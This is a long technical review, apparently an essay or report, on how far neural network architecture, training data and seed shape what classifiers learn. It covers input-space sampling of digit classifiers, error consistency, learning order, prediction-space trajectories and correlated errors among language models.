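In the abstract of the published paper, Liu and colleagues state that both networks mapped most unrecognisable images to very negative logits. In the introduction, they speculate that both use background darkness as a "backdoor" to the right answer. They are more cautious when describing the experiments, calling all the results "model-specific" and warning that a different architecture, initialisation, optimiser or dataset would change them. They did not aim to compare architectures, and the sampler had not converged on ResNet-18.

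A claim about "most" images depends on the heights of the histogram. The ResNet-18 run found images with logits of −220, but this doesn't show that such images are common, because the sampler is designed to find rare outputs. The abstract's claim may well be true, and a few thousand random images would be enough to check it.

The evidence for a shared dark-background cue is also weaker for ResNet-18. Suppose its logit rose linearly with the share of black pixels, from −220 for static (0.4% black) to 20 for an image that is 90% black. Images at a logit of −33 would then be about 70% black, and an observer would notice them getting darker well before that. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious pattern between −220 and −33. So either typical static has a logit much closer to −33, or something other than black pixels determines the logit over most of the range.

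### Precision and recall over every image

The follow-up study in which people scored sampled texts originally covered image classifiers. In its first version, from December 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced OmniInput, a method for measuring how well a network's confident classifications match human judgement across the whole input space. The later version, *OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers language and vision models.

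The method adapts two standard measures. Precision is the share of images classified as 1s that really are 1s, and recall is the share of all 1s that the network finds. Normally, researchers calculate them on a labelled test set. Here, people look at sampled images from each logit bin and score each from 0 (not a 1 at all) to 1 (clearly a 1). Let r(z) be the average score in bin z, and let ρ(z) be the estimated number of images in it. If the network accepts every image with a logit of at least λ, then

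precision(λ) = Σ r(z) ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

recall(λ) = Σ r(z) ρ(z) / N

where the sums run over all bins with z ≥ λ, and N is the number of possible images that people would accept as 1s. Nobody knows N, but it is the same for every network, so the ratio of two networks' recalls doesn't depend on it.

The number of images differs so much between bins that the most common type of image dominates precision. Suppose there are three bins, each with e^10 times fewer images than the one below it. None of the images in the lowest bin are 1s, half of those in the middle bin are, and all of those in the highest bin are. If the network accepts all three bins, precision is about 0.002%. Excluding the lowest bin raises precision to 50% without changing recall, because that bin contains no 1s. Accepting only the highest bin raises precision to 100% but reduces recall by a factor of about 11,000.

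The example also shows that recall depends more on an accurate histogram than precision does when one bin is far larger than the rest. Precision is then close to that bin's human score, and even a large error in the bin's height barely changes it. But any error in a bin's count carries over to the estimated number of 1s in it, which affects recall.

### Convolutional and fully connected networks compared

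In the first version of OmniInput, Liu and colleagues compared four networks on the same two digits. One was the small convolutional design, and another was an MLP with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The other two were residual networks. One was a classifier trained on digits with added noise, and the other was a generative model that learned what 1s look like rather than how to distinguish them from 0s. They describe every network, apparently including the MLP, as starting with the one-hot code and the 3-by-3 filters, so the MLP may not have been fully connected throughout.

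On ordinary datasets, the networks performed similarly. The table gives the percentage of other images that each network accepts as 1s when its threshold is set to accept 95% of real 1s.

| Images to reject | Convolutional | MLP | Residual, trained with noise | Residual, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0s | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
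| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.78 | 6.68 | 4.60 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 1.98 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| QMNIST (reconstructed MNIST digits) | 21.08 | 13.24 | 14.17 | 10.55 |

The high percentages for QMNIST are probably due to networks accepting 1s. About 11% of MNIST-style digits are 1s, so if the QMNIST images included them, a network that accepted 95% of the 1s and nothing else would score between 10% and 11%. The ranking of the three classifiers also depends on the dataset, with the convolutional network doing best on the Japanese characters and worst on everything else.

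The images the sampler found differed much more. The convolutional network gave high logits to images with black backgrounds, as in the earlier study. The MLP gave high logits to inverted 0s, which are dark where a 0's stroke would be bright. The residual network trained with noise gave them to recognisable 1s.

The difference between the convolutional network and the MLP fits their designs. An MLP has separate weights for every position, so it can respond to darkness exactly where the stroke of a 0 usually lies. The convolutional network's average pooling makes a response to overall darkness easier to learn. Both cues reflect the same fact about the data, that 1s are dark in places where 0s are bright, but they are still different functions. For example, an image of static with a black ring in the middle matches the MLP's cue well, although most of the image isn't black.

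Liu and colleagues did not run each network on the images sampled from the other. They left this for future work, because an image that is typical of a logit for one network may be untypical of the same logit for another. This is a reasonable objection if the aim is to score each network's own confident classifications. But to learn whether two networks compute the same function, one needs to compare their outputs on each other's images, as *Model-diff* later did with inputs to language models.

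The human scores for the MLP suggest that its cue was at least somewhat related to the digit. They averaged 0.73 at a logit of 17 and 0.48 at 14, compared with about 0.2 between −19 and −22. An inverted 0 has a bright centre with darkness around it, which may be why people often accepted it as a 1. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), an automatic measure that compares sets of images using the features of a pretrained network, gave the opposite ranking. FID should be lower for better images, but it was 434 at a logit of 17 and 405 at −22, so the method still needs human judges.

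The network that produced recognisable 1s differed from the others in both architecture and training data. Separating the two influences would require the same residual network trained without noise, but Liu and colleagues left out the ordinary residual network because it was difficult to sample. In the earlier study, an ordinary ResNet-18 produced unrecognisable images at the same kind of logits. The two residual networks may differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that noise in the training data had a large effect. That would make sense, because a network trained only on clean digits has no examples of what to output for static. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments are not a conclusive study of architectures or training methods.

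### Results on photographs and film reviews

Liu and colleagues also sampled a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 88%. A ten-class network has no single logit, so they used the logarithm of the probability it gave a chosen class as the output, which is 0 when the network is certain and negative otherwise. The images they sampled near 0 were unrecognisable, and precision was zero. A different sampler, which favours high outputs rather than trying to visit all outputs equally, found the same kinds of image. A residual network trained on CIFAR-100, with 62% accuracy, gave similar results.

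They noted that static was rare at the logits of the digit test images, whereas many uninformative images had the same CIFAR-10 network outputs as the test photographs. This contrast is partly due to the choice of scale. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so every confident classification falls just below it. If the digit network's logits were converted into log-probabilities of the class "0", both −20 and −55 would come within a few billionths of 0, and typical static would share a bin with the most confidently classified test 0s.

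The CIFAR experiments tested only one architecture, so they can't establish whether others behave the same way. They do show that networks can also be confident about meaningless images when the task isn't recognising white digits on black.

In a later version of the study, Liu and colleagues found something similar in DistilBERT, a small text transformer that they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy. Sampled texts with a strongly positive logit were meaningless lists of words that included "dazzling", "vibrant" or "inspiring". They point out that a classifier learns only which class an input belongs to, assuming that the input comes from the same source as the training data. To recognise that an input doesn't belong to any class, it would also have to learn which inputs are likely. This applies to any architecture trained in the usual way.

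### Whether the training data alone could explain the results

Two networks might both classify static as a 0 because static resembles 0s more than 1s. Liu and colleagues tested this idea for the convolutional network by measuring the average pixel distance from static, which was 0.3121 for 0s and 0.3236 for 1s. A network that classifies unfamiliar images by their resemblance to familiar ones would therefore give static a negative logit, whatever its architecture.

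But these distances have little to do with darkness. Their values fit a mean squared difference between pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a digit pixel with value x, the mean squared difference from a random pixel is

1/3 − x(1 − x)

The expected squared difference between a pixel and uniform random static is 1/3 if the pixel is black or white, and 1/12 if it is halfway between. All-black and all-white images are therefore equally far from static. The MNIST 0s are closer to static than the 1s only because they contain more grey pixels. Grey pixels occur along the edges of strokes, and a 0 has a longer outline than a 1.

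The two distances also differ by only 0.0115. The average distance between a 0 and a 1 is 0.1652, so static is about twice as far from either digit as the digits are from each other. At that distance, how a network classifies static depends mainly on how it extrapolates.

A rule that tells 0s from 1s by counting black pixels would have to extrapolate far to classify static. Suppose a typical 1 is 90% black and a typical 0 is 75% black, which are illustrative but realistic figures for MNIST. Each is then 7.5 percentage points from the midpoint of 82.5%. Static is about 0.4% black, because only one of the 256 grey levels is black. That puts it about 82 points below the midpoint, on the same side as a typical 0 but about 11 times as far away.

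If the logit is proportional to this distance and a typical 0 has a logit of −5, typical static would have a logit of about −55, which is where the convolutional network's peak lies. The study doesn't give the average logit of a 0, so this match shows only that the sizes are compatible. Under the same rule, a network would be far less confident about any real digit than about typical static.

Other simple cues would have the same effect. If the average brightness is 8% for a 1, 17% for a 0 and 50% for static, a rule based on brightness would also classify static as a 0, and would place it about 8 times as far from the midpoint as a typical 0. A rule based on the total length of edges would do the same, because a 0 has more edges than a 1 and static has more than either. The edge rule responds to strokes, not to the background. Two networks could therefore share the negative peak while relying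 on different cues, and we cannot infer from the peak alone which cue either of them uses.

### How rare the test-like logits are

The counting rule also gives an idea of how rare images with the logits of real digits should be. The logarithm of the number of images with exactly k black pixels is

ln C(784, k) + (784 − k) ln 255

where C(784, k) is the number of ways to choose the k black pixels, and each of the other pixels can take any of 255 values. For k = 588, or 75% black, this is about 1,524. For k = 706, or 90% black, it is about 683. The logarithm of the total number of images is 4,347, and nearly all of them have only a few black pixels. Images as black as a 0 are therefore rarer than typical static by a factor of about e^2800, and images as black as a 1 by about e^3700.

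Liu and colleagues estimated a plausible factor of e^2000 at a logit of −20, but an impossible e^5500 at a logit of 18. The abstract of the published paper gives no numbers for the rarity, only the qualitative claim about very negative logits. It seems safe to conclude that images with positive logits are extraordinarily rare for the convolutional network, but not to use the estimated factors to compare it with another network.

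The steep fall in the histogram doesn't identify the cue either. Any rule that gives high logits only when hundreds of pixels have particular values produces a fall of this size, whether the rule concerns the shape of a digit or the number of black pixels.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Liu and colleagues trained only one network of each design on the full-size digits, so differences between the designs, such as the much wider range of ResNet-18's logits, can't be compared with the differences between random seeds of the same design. Because their accuracies differ, the networks must also disagree on at least 2.2% of the test set.

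A better experiment would be to train perhaps ten copies each of a plain convolutional network, the same network with skip connections, and an MLP, all to similar accuracy, and record their logits for 10,000 images of static. This requires no special sampler. If all thirty networks gave negative logits, architecture probably wouldn't explain the sign. The logits could still differ in size between architectures, and the spread among the ten copies of each would show whether the difference was more than chance.

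Changing the training digits would then help to identify the cue. One version could use thicker 1s and thinner 0s, so that the 0s have more black pixels than the 1s. Another could turn every pixel fully black or fully white, which makes all digits equally distant from static. The explanations predict different signs for the logit of static:

| Training digits | Number of black pixels | Pixel distance | Length of edges |
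|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | negative | negative | negative |
| Thick 1s and thin 0s | positive | negative | negative |
| Pixels fully black or white | negative | no preference | negative |

For this experiment, the networks should receive each grey level as a single number. With the one-hot code, a network trained only on black and white pixels would never update its weights for the other 254 levels, so its response to static would depend largely on those weights' random starting values.

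Researchers would still need the sampler to find the rare images with high logits. They could run it on several copies of each design and test every network on the images sampled from all the others. For example, an MLP that responds to inverted 0s should give a high logit to static with a black ring, while a network that counts black pixels should give it a negative one. If copies of the same design gave such images similar logits and different designs did not, the architecture would have affected which cue the networks learned.

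## Agreement on ordinary test images, during and after training

Most comparisons of architectures use photographs and handwriting, the kinds of images people use classifiers on, although almost every possible image is random static. Running both networks on the same test set is easy, but interpreting their agreement is harder, since two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right.

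### Error consistency

Suppose two networks each classify 90% of the test images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so they would be right or wrong together on 82%. In general, for networks with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

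κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two networks are right or wrong together on 94% of the images, κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. Out of 100 images, both are right on 87, both are wrong on 7, and each is wrong on 3 that the other gets right. Seven of each network's ten mistakes are therefore shared, compared with one expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of kappa for neural networks under the name error consistency.

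*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets kappa as a probability of copying. Suppose the second network copies the first with probability c and otherwise answers independently, with the same accuracy. The observed agreement is then c + (1 − c) × expected agreement, and the formula gives κ = c. A kappa of 0.67 would therefore result if one network copied the other on two thirds of the images and answered independently on the rest.

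Kappa corrects for accuracy, but the values it can take still depend on the two networks' accuracies. Networks with accuracies p₁ and p₂ can be right or wrong together on at most a fraction 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the images. Somepalli and colleagues trained a vision transformer and a residual network with accuracies of 75.5% and 95.3%, so kappa could not exceed 0.26 even if the transformer repeated all the residual network's mistakes. If one network is perfect and the other isn't, kappa is always zero, and if both are perfect it is undefined. One of Liu and colleagues' two digit classifiers made no test errors, so their kappa is zero whatever cues they use.

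Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answer a network gives. If one network mistakes a dog for a cat and another mistakes it for a lorry, the two count as agreeing. A high kappa doesn't prove that two networks use the same cue, because some images, such as blurred or mislabelled ones, are hard for almost any method. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

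The 50 residual networks of D'Amour and colleagues provide a baseline kappa for networks that differ only in random seed. Pairs of them disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet validation images, so they were right or wrong together on at least 84%. At their accuracy, we would expect 63% by chance, which makes kappa at least 0.56.

As a baseline from number theory, Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers, identical except for the seed, to sort elliptic curves into two kinds using 128 numbers computed from each curve. On average, two of them agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and Konda concludes that all 50 effectively compute the same function. But the networks were about 99.1% accurate, so two networks with unrelated mistakes would agree on 98.2% of the curves, and kappa is only about 0.55. On average, a little under half of one network's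 mistakes are not shared by another.

### Convolutional networks with and without skip connections

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 publicly available convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. These included five residual networks, five plain networks (AlexNet, from 2012, and four versions of the deeper VGG network), and three DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The researchers tested them on ordinary photographs as well as line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks make more mistakes on these altered images, so there are more errors to compare using kappa.

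On 160 line drawings, pairs of networks from the same family had higher kappas on average than pairs from different families, such as a residual network and a VGG, but consistency was high for both. The article gives no separate average for plain against residual networks. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth (121 and 18 layers) and in how their layers are connected. They classified only 24% and 20% of the drawings correctly, but they were both right or both wrong on about 93%. With those accuracies, the highest possible kappa was about 0.88.

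The result was similar for CORnet-S, a more unusual design modelled on the primate visual system. It is recurrent, meaning that it passes signals through some of its layers repeatedly. Its kappa with the 50-layer residual network was 0.711 on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Vision models are much less consistent with people, and *LAION-C* (2025) still finds kappas of only 0.15 to 0.45.

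Geirhos and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks make consistent errors regardless of architecture. Their evidence supports this well for differences in skip connections, depth and recurrence, but it doesn't extend to designs without convolution. The two kappas above also come from altered images rather than ordinary photographs. Networks trained only on photographs may fail on the same line drawings because the drawings lack the texture the networks usually depend on. The value of 0.793 is also the highest of 120 pairs, so it is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

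The comparison used one trained copy of each architecture, so it has no baseline for how much copies of the same architecture agree when trained from different random seeds. All 16 networks also learned from the same photographs. The high kappas show that the differences in design mattered little under those conditions, but not how much of the agreement came from the data.

### The order in which networks learn images

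While kappa compares two networks at a single moment, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, followed collections of networks through training. In one experiment, they trained 27 copies of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with different seeds. After each pass through the data, they recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly.

By the end of training, each copy was about 76% accurate. A histogram of the share of copies that classified each image correctly had two peaks, one near 0 for images that almost every copy got wrong and one near 1 for images that almost every copy got right. If the copies' mistakes were unrelated, the histogram would have a single peak around 0.76, with most images between 0.6 and 0.9.

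The two peaks appeared early in training. Before training, the share of copies that classified each image correctly was close to chance. Within a few passes through the training data, most images were at 0, meaning no copy classified them correctly, and a small group was at 1, meaning every copy did. As accuracy rose, images moved from the lower peak to the upper one, with few in between. Once a copy had classified an image correctly, it rarely got it wrong later. The copies therefore learned to classify the images in a similar order.

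These shares determine the average kappa. Let q be the share of a large collection of equally accurate networks that classify an image correctly. For two networks picked at random from the collection,

κ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

where p is their accuracy and Var(q) is the variance of q across the images. If every image has a share of exactly 0 or 1, kappa is 1, and if all images have the same share, it is 0. Suppose that every network gets 70% of the images right, every network gets 10% wrong, and half the networks get each of the remaining 20% right. Accuracy is then 80%, the variance is 0.11, and kappa is 0.11 / 0.16 = 0.69. A clear pair of peaks is thus compatible with many disagreements on the images between them.

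To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over all of training. Images that networks learn early score high, and images they never learn score near 0. The correlation of these scores was 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 residual networks, 0.97 between the residual networks and six DenseNets, and 0.87 between the residual networks and 22 AlexNets.

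DenseNet's correlation is so close to the seed baseline that its connection design can have had little effect on the order in which it learned the images. Some of the small gap may come from averaging over only six copies. AlexNet's correlation is more clearly below the baseline, but AlexNet also misclassified 45% of the test images, compared with 24% for the residual network, and never learned many of the images that the residual network learned late. All three correlations compare group averages, in which differences between individual networks largely cancel out, so two single networks would be less alike.

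Comparing the networks at equal accuracy partly removes this problem. Hacohen and colleagues compared the majority vote of the residual networks with that of the AlexNets at points in training where the two votes were equally accurate. Few images were classified correctly by one group and incorrectly by the other. Once the AlexNets stopped improving, with their vote at about 60% accuracy, the residual networks learned the remaining images that only the AlexNets had classified correctly, and then images that neither group had.

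The order in which networks learned images also held across many changes within an architecture, including changes to the optimiser, learning rate, width and number of layers. Networks evidently don't need to share any training images to learn in the same order, as long as their images come from the same source. When Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into separate parts and trained a group of networks on each, the groups learned a common test set in almost exactly the same order.

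Gradient-based training does not always make networks learn examples in a common order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks on artificial images of coloured stripes, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. The networks learned the task, but the histogram of the share of networks that classified each image correctly had one broad peak for most of training, and two peaks reappeared only partly at the end. For 100 fully connected networks trained to separate points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, the shares looked as they would if the networks had learned independently. The common order also vanished when the researchers gave photographs random labels, although the networks memorised all of them.

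A comparison with AdaBoost, an older method that isn't a neural network, tested whether some photographs are simply easier, so that any learning method would follow the same order. AdaBoost adds simple classifiers one at a time, each giving more weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. When it learned CIFAR-10 images from their pixels, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of a group of convolutional networks. When it instead received features from a network already trained on ImageNet, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

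These controls suggest that the shared order comes from neural networks combined with natural data. The artificial tasks show that gradient-based training alone does not produce it, and the AdaBoost results make it unlikely that examples have the same order of difficulty for every learning method. AdaBoost is an imperfect control, though, because it gives extra weight to hard examples. A better control would be a method that is not a neural network but weights all examples equally.

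Networks that learn images in the same order may still rely on different cues. For example, a network that counts black pixels and one that recognises strokes could both learn to classify a thin, upright 1 early in training.

Agreement also fell as the images became less natural. Hacohen and colleagues ran their 27 residual networks on images from outside the ImageNet classes and measured the largest share of networks that gave an image the same label. Agreement was highest on the ImageNet test set, lower on photographs of rooms from another collection, lower still on images from a generative network, and lowest on random pixel noise, though always higher than for random labels. These networks shared an architecture and a training set, so changing only the seed makes the learned mapping vary much more on images unlike ordinary photographs.

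### Predictions as points in one space

The learning-order experiments mainly recorded which answers were right, not how confident the networks were. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared all the probabilities that networks output, and included fully connected networks and vision transformers.

They represented each network as a single point whose coordinates are its probabilities for every class on every image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes. The ten probabilities for an image add up to 1, so nine can vary freely and the space has 450,000 dimensions. Classifiers of any architecture can be placed in this space because the coordinates depend only on their outputs.

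The distance between two networks is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the N images:

d = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

Here pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c for image n. If they give identical probabilities, the inner sum is 1 and the distance is 0. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives them 90% and 10%. If the other gives 50% and 50%, the inner sum is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894 and the distance is 0.11, which rises to 0.51 if the other gives 10% and 90%.

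Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture and its size, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of images per training step, the random seed, and whether training used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly flipped and cropped images. About 70 snapshots of each run gave 151,407 points. They used a relative of principal component analysis to look for the few directions that best preserve the distances between the points.

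Three directions accounted for 76% of the "stress", a measure of how much of the pattern of distances is preserved when the data is reduced to those directions, and fifty accounted for 98%. The networks had stayed in a thin, curved region of the 450,000-dimensional space. Mao and colleagues call this region a low-dimensional manifold. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 snapshots, the corresponding figures were 84% and 96%.

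Some of this similarity comes from the set-up. Untrained networks give every class roughly the same probability, so all the runs start with similar predictions, and successful runs end close to the correct labels. But these endpoints don't determine the path between them. The most direct path would require a network to improve on every image at the same rate, and none of the architectures followed it.

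Mao and colleagues preserved the distances almost as well with a picture built from only four points: complete ignorance, the correct labels, an average of networks early in training, and an average of networks late in training. They suggest that all the networks fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last, which agrees with the results on learning order.

However, they found a low-dimensional region with artificial data too, including data without the uneven structure typical of natural datasets. Ten directions explained 87% of the stress when training began near ignorance, and 85% when it began from ten different points. Hacohen and colleagues had found that networks did not learn examples in a common order on some of their artificial tasks. Networks may therefore stay within a few dimensions without learning examples in the same order, and low dimensionality alone is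 weak evidence that they learn a common function.

### How architecture separates the paths

Within the shared region, different architectures followed distinguishable paths. Mao and colleagues compared the paths at equal progress towards the correct labels, so two networks that learned the same things at different speeds counted as following the same path. When they grouped nearby paths together, the groups corresponded mainly to architectures. The optimiser and the number of images per step were the next most important factors. Their effect was visible in convolutional networks, where runs with Adam resembled one another. Learning rate, weight decay and the seed made little difference.

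The convolutional networks formed one large group, including a plain network called AllCNN, small and large residual networks, and ConvMixer, which works on patches. Fully connected networks and vision transformers formed the other. Within each group, the average distance between paths was about 0.1, a little less than the distance between a 90%/10% prediction and a 50%/50% prediction in the two-class example. The small and large residual networks followed nearly the same path, but the large one moved along it faster.

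The architectures separated further on the test images. Three directions explained 63% of the stress and fifty explained 95%, both less than on the training images. The difference is partly due to the median error rates.

| Architecture | Weights (millions) | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 | 1.5 | 39.7 |
| AllCNN (plain convolutional) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 15.4 |
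| Small residual | 0.3 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| Large residual | 43.9 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| ConvMixer | 0.6 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Vision transformer | 9.5 | 0.3 | 32.7 |

Nearly all the networks fitted the training labels, so they had to give similar answers on the training images, but this didn't require them to agree on the test images. The fully connected and large residual networks must differ on at least 30.1% of the test images because of their gap in accuracy alone, so much of the distance between these two architectures may reflect how well they generalise rather than which cues they use.

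The plain and small residual networks are a fairer comparison, because their median test errors differ by only 2.2 percentage points. Their paths on the test images were close to each other and to ConvMixer's, but far from those of the fully connected networks and vision transformers. This is the most direct evidence so far that, on ordinary images, skip connections change the learned mapping much less than convolution does.

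Networks of the same architecture also made similar predictions on the test images despite differences in training. According to Mao and colleagues, all the fully connected networks made the same kind of mistakes, and all the convolutional networks were right on generally the same images. However, training with flipped and cropped images moved the fully connected networks and transformers onto a separate test path, but had only a minor effect on the convolutional networks. A convolutional network already treats a pattern similarly wherever it appears, so it probably has less to learn from shifted copies.

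These results fit the high consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found. All their networks were convolutional, so they would belong to the same large group. A study restricted to that group could easily underestimate how much architecture matters, because the networks all share the most influential design choice.

### Correlated errors among language models

Public leaderboards hold hundreds of language models' answers to the same questions, which allows much larger comparisons. But the models differ in training data, size and later tuning as well as in design, and developers often don't disclose these details.

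*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Unlike kappa, this measure distinguishes between different mistakes. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four answers per question, the rate averaged 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the three wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

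They then estimated that, on the HuggingFace leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between models, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more. The effect of architecture is hard to isolate because models with the same base architecture often start from the same pretrained weights, and so share the data used to train those weights.

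More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. If two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimates for Helm imply 13.5 percentage points more agreement. Better models may converge on similar functions. Or they may fail only on questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key, in which case their agreement would have little to do with how they work.

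Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Independently trained models would be very unlikely to agree this closely, considering how often two copies of one image classifier disagree when trained from different random seeds, so an undisclosed common origin seems more likely.

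Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each 75% accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

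The format of the questions can also create agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in 24 models' mistakes after accounting for overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. It stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mainly on one small model. A mild letter preference couldn't explain the Helm result. If, on questions both models get wrong, each chooses A half the time and the other two wrong answers a quarter of the time each, they agree on 37.5% of those questions rather than 60%.

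Numbers from different studies are not always comparable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations stayed high without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters' errors are partly the same because both subtract the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who answered 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

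Models' errors are only moderately less correlated across families than within them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models from five families judge true and false claims. They read the judgements from the models' text outputs and, using linear classifiers, from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, errors on false claims had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35.

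When two models have equal error rates, this correlation equals kappa. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time at a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% of the time at 0.26. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be 1%. Most of the excess over 1% therefore remains between models from different families, which may still share much of their training text.

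### Shared training data as a rival explanation

Separating the effect of architecture from that of data requires models that share one but not the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came close in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with two Falcon3 models from the same developer. One is a transformer, which uses attention to look back at every earlier word. The other uses Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead.

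They measured similarity with a new statistic called CAPA, which extends error consistency in two ways. It treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. The observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

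a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. The rest of the formula is the same as for kappa.

Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on the hardest questions, which is some evidence that difficult questions don't explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar data for this training.

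For the Falcon comparison, they added Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy from other developers.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

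Goel and colleagues infer that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. The base models support this, since the two Falcon models resemble each other more than either resembles a model from another developer. The tuned models fit less well, because the Falcon transformer is closer to the Llama and Mistral transformers than to Falcon's own Mamba model. Among both base and tuned models, Llama and Mistral are also closer to the Falcon transformer than to the Falcon Mamba model, as one would expect if architecture had some effect of its own.

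CAPA gives low scores to uncertain models, even identical ones. If two copies of the same model always give 60% to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero although the copies compute the same function. The low values for the base models therefore don't mean that their answers are almost unrelated, and the differences in the table may partly reflect how confident each model is.

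Each stage also has only one Falcon model of each architecture. A clearer test would train several transformers and several Mamba models on each of two separate collections of text. The results on learning order suggest that the two collections should contain different kinds of text, because image networks trained on separate samples from the same source still learned in almost the same order.

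## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training data

Two networks can agree on test images while using different cues, because in ordinary photographs many cues point to the same label. To find out which cue a network relies on, researchers can build a training set in which two cues each predict the label, train the network on it, and then test it on images where the cues point to different labels.

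### How to read off which cue a network uses

Suppose the training images show red triangles (class 1), green squares (class 2) and blue circles (class 3). A network can classify all of them by colour alone or by shape alone. A red square distinguishes the two rules, because the colour rule puts it in class 1 and the shape rule puts it in class 2, while class 3 fits neither rule.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested networks on equal numbers of images for every combination of cues. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations. The cues match in three of them, as in training, and conflict in the other six. The "unbiased accuracy" for colour is the share of answers across all nine that follow the colour, and the accuracy for shape is defined the same way. The table gives both accuracies for four imaginary networks, all of which classify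 the matching images perfectly.

| Network | Conflicting images: follows colour | Conflicting images: follows shape | Conflicting images: neither | Unbiased accuracy, colour | Unbiased accuracy, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Uses only shape | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Mostly uses colour | 70% | 30% | 0% | 80% | 53% |
| Knows only the training combinations and guesses otherwise | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% | 56% |

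An ordinary test set contains only matching images, where colour and shape give the same answer, so all four networks would score 100% on it. A network that ignores shape still scores 33% for shape, because colour gives it the right answer on the matching images.

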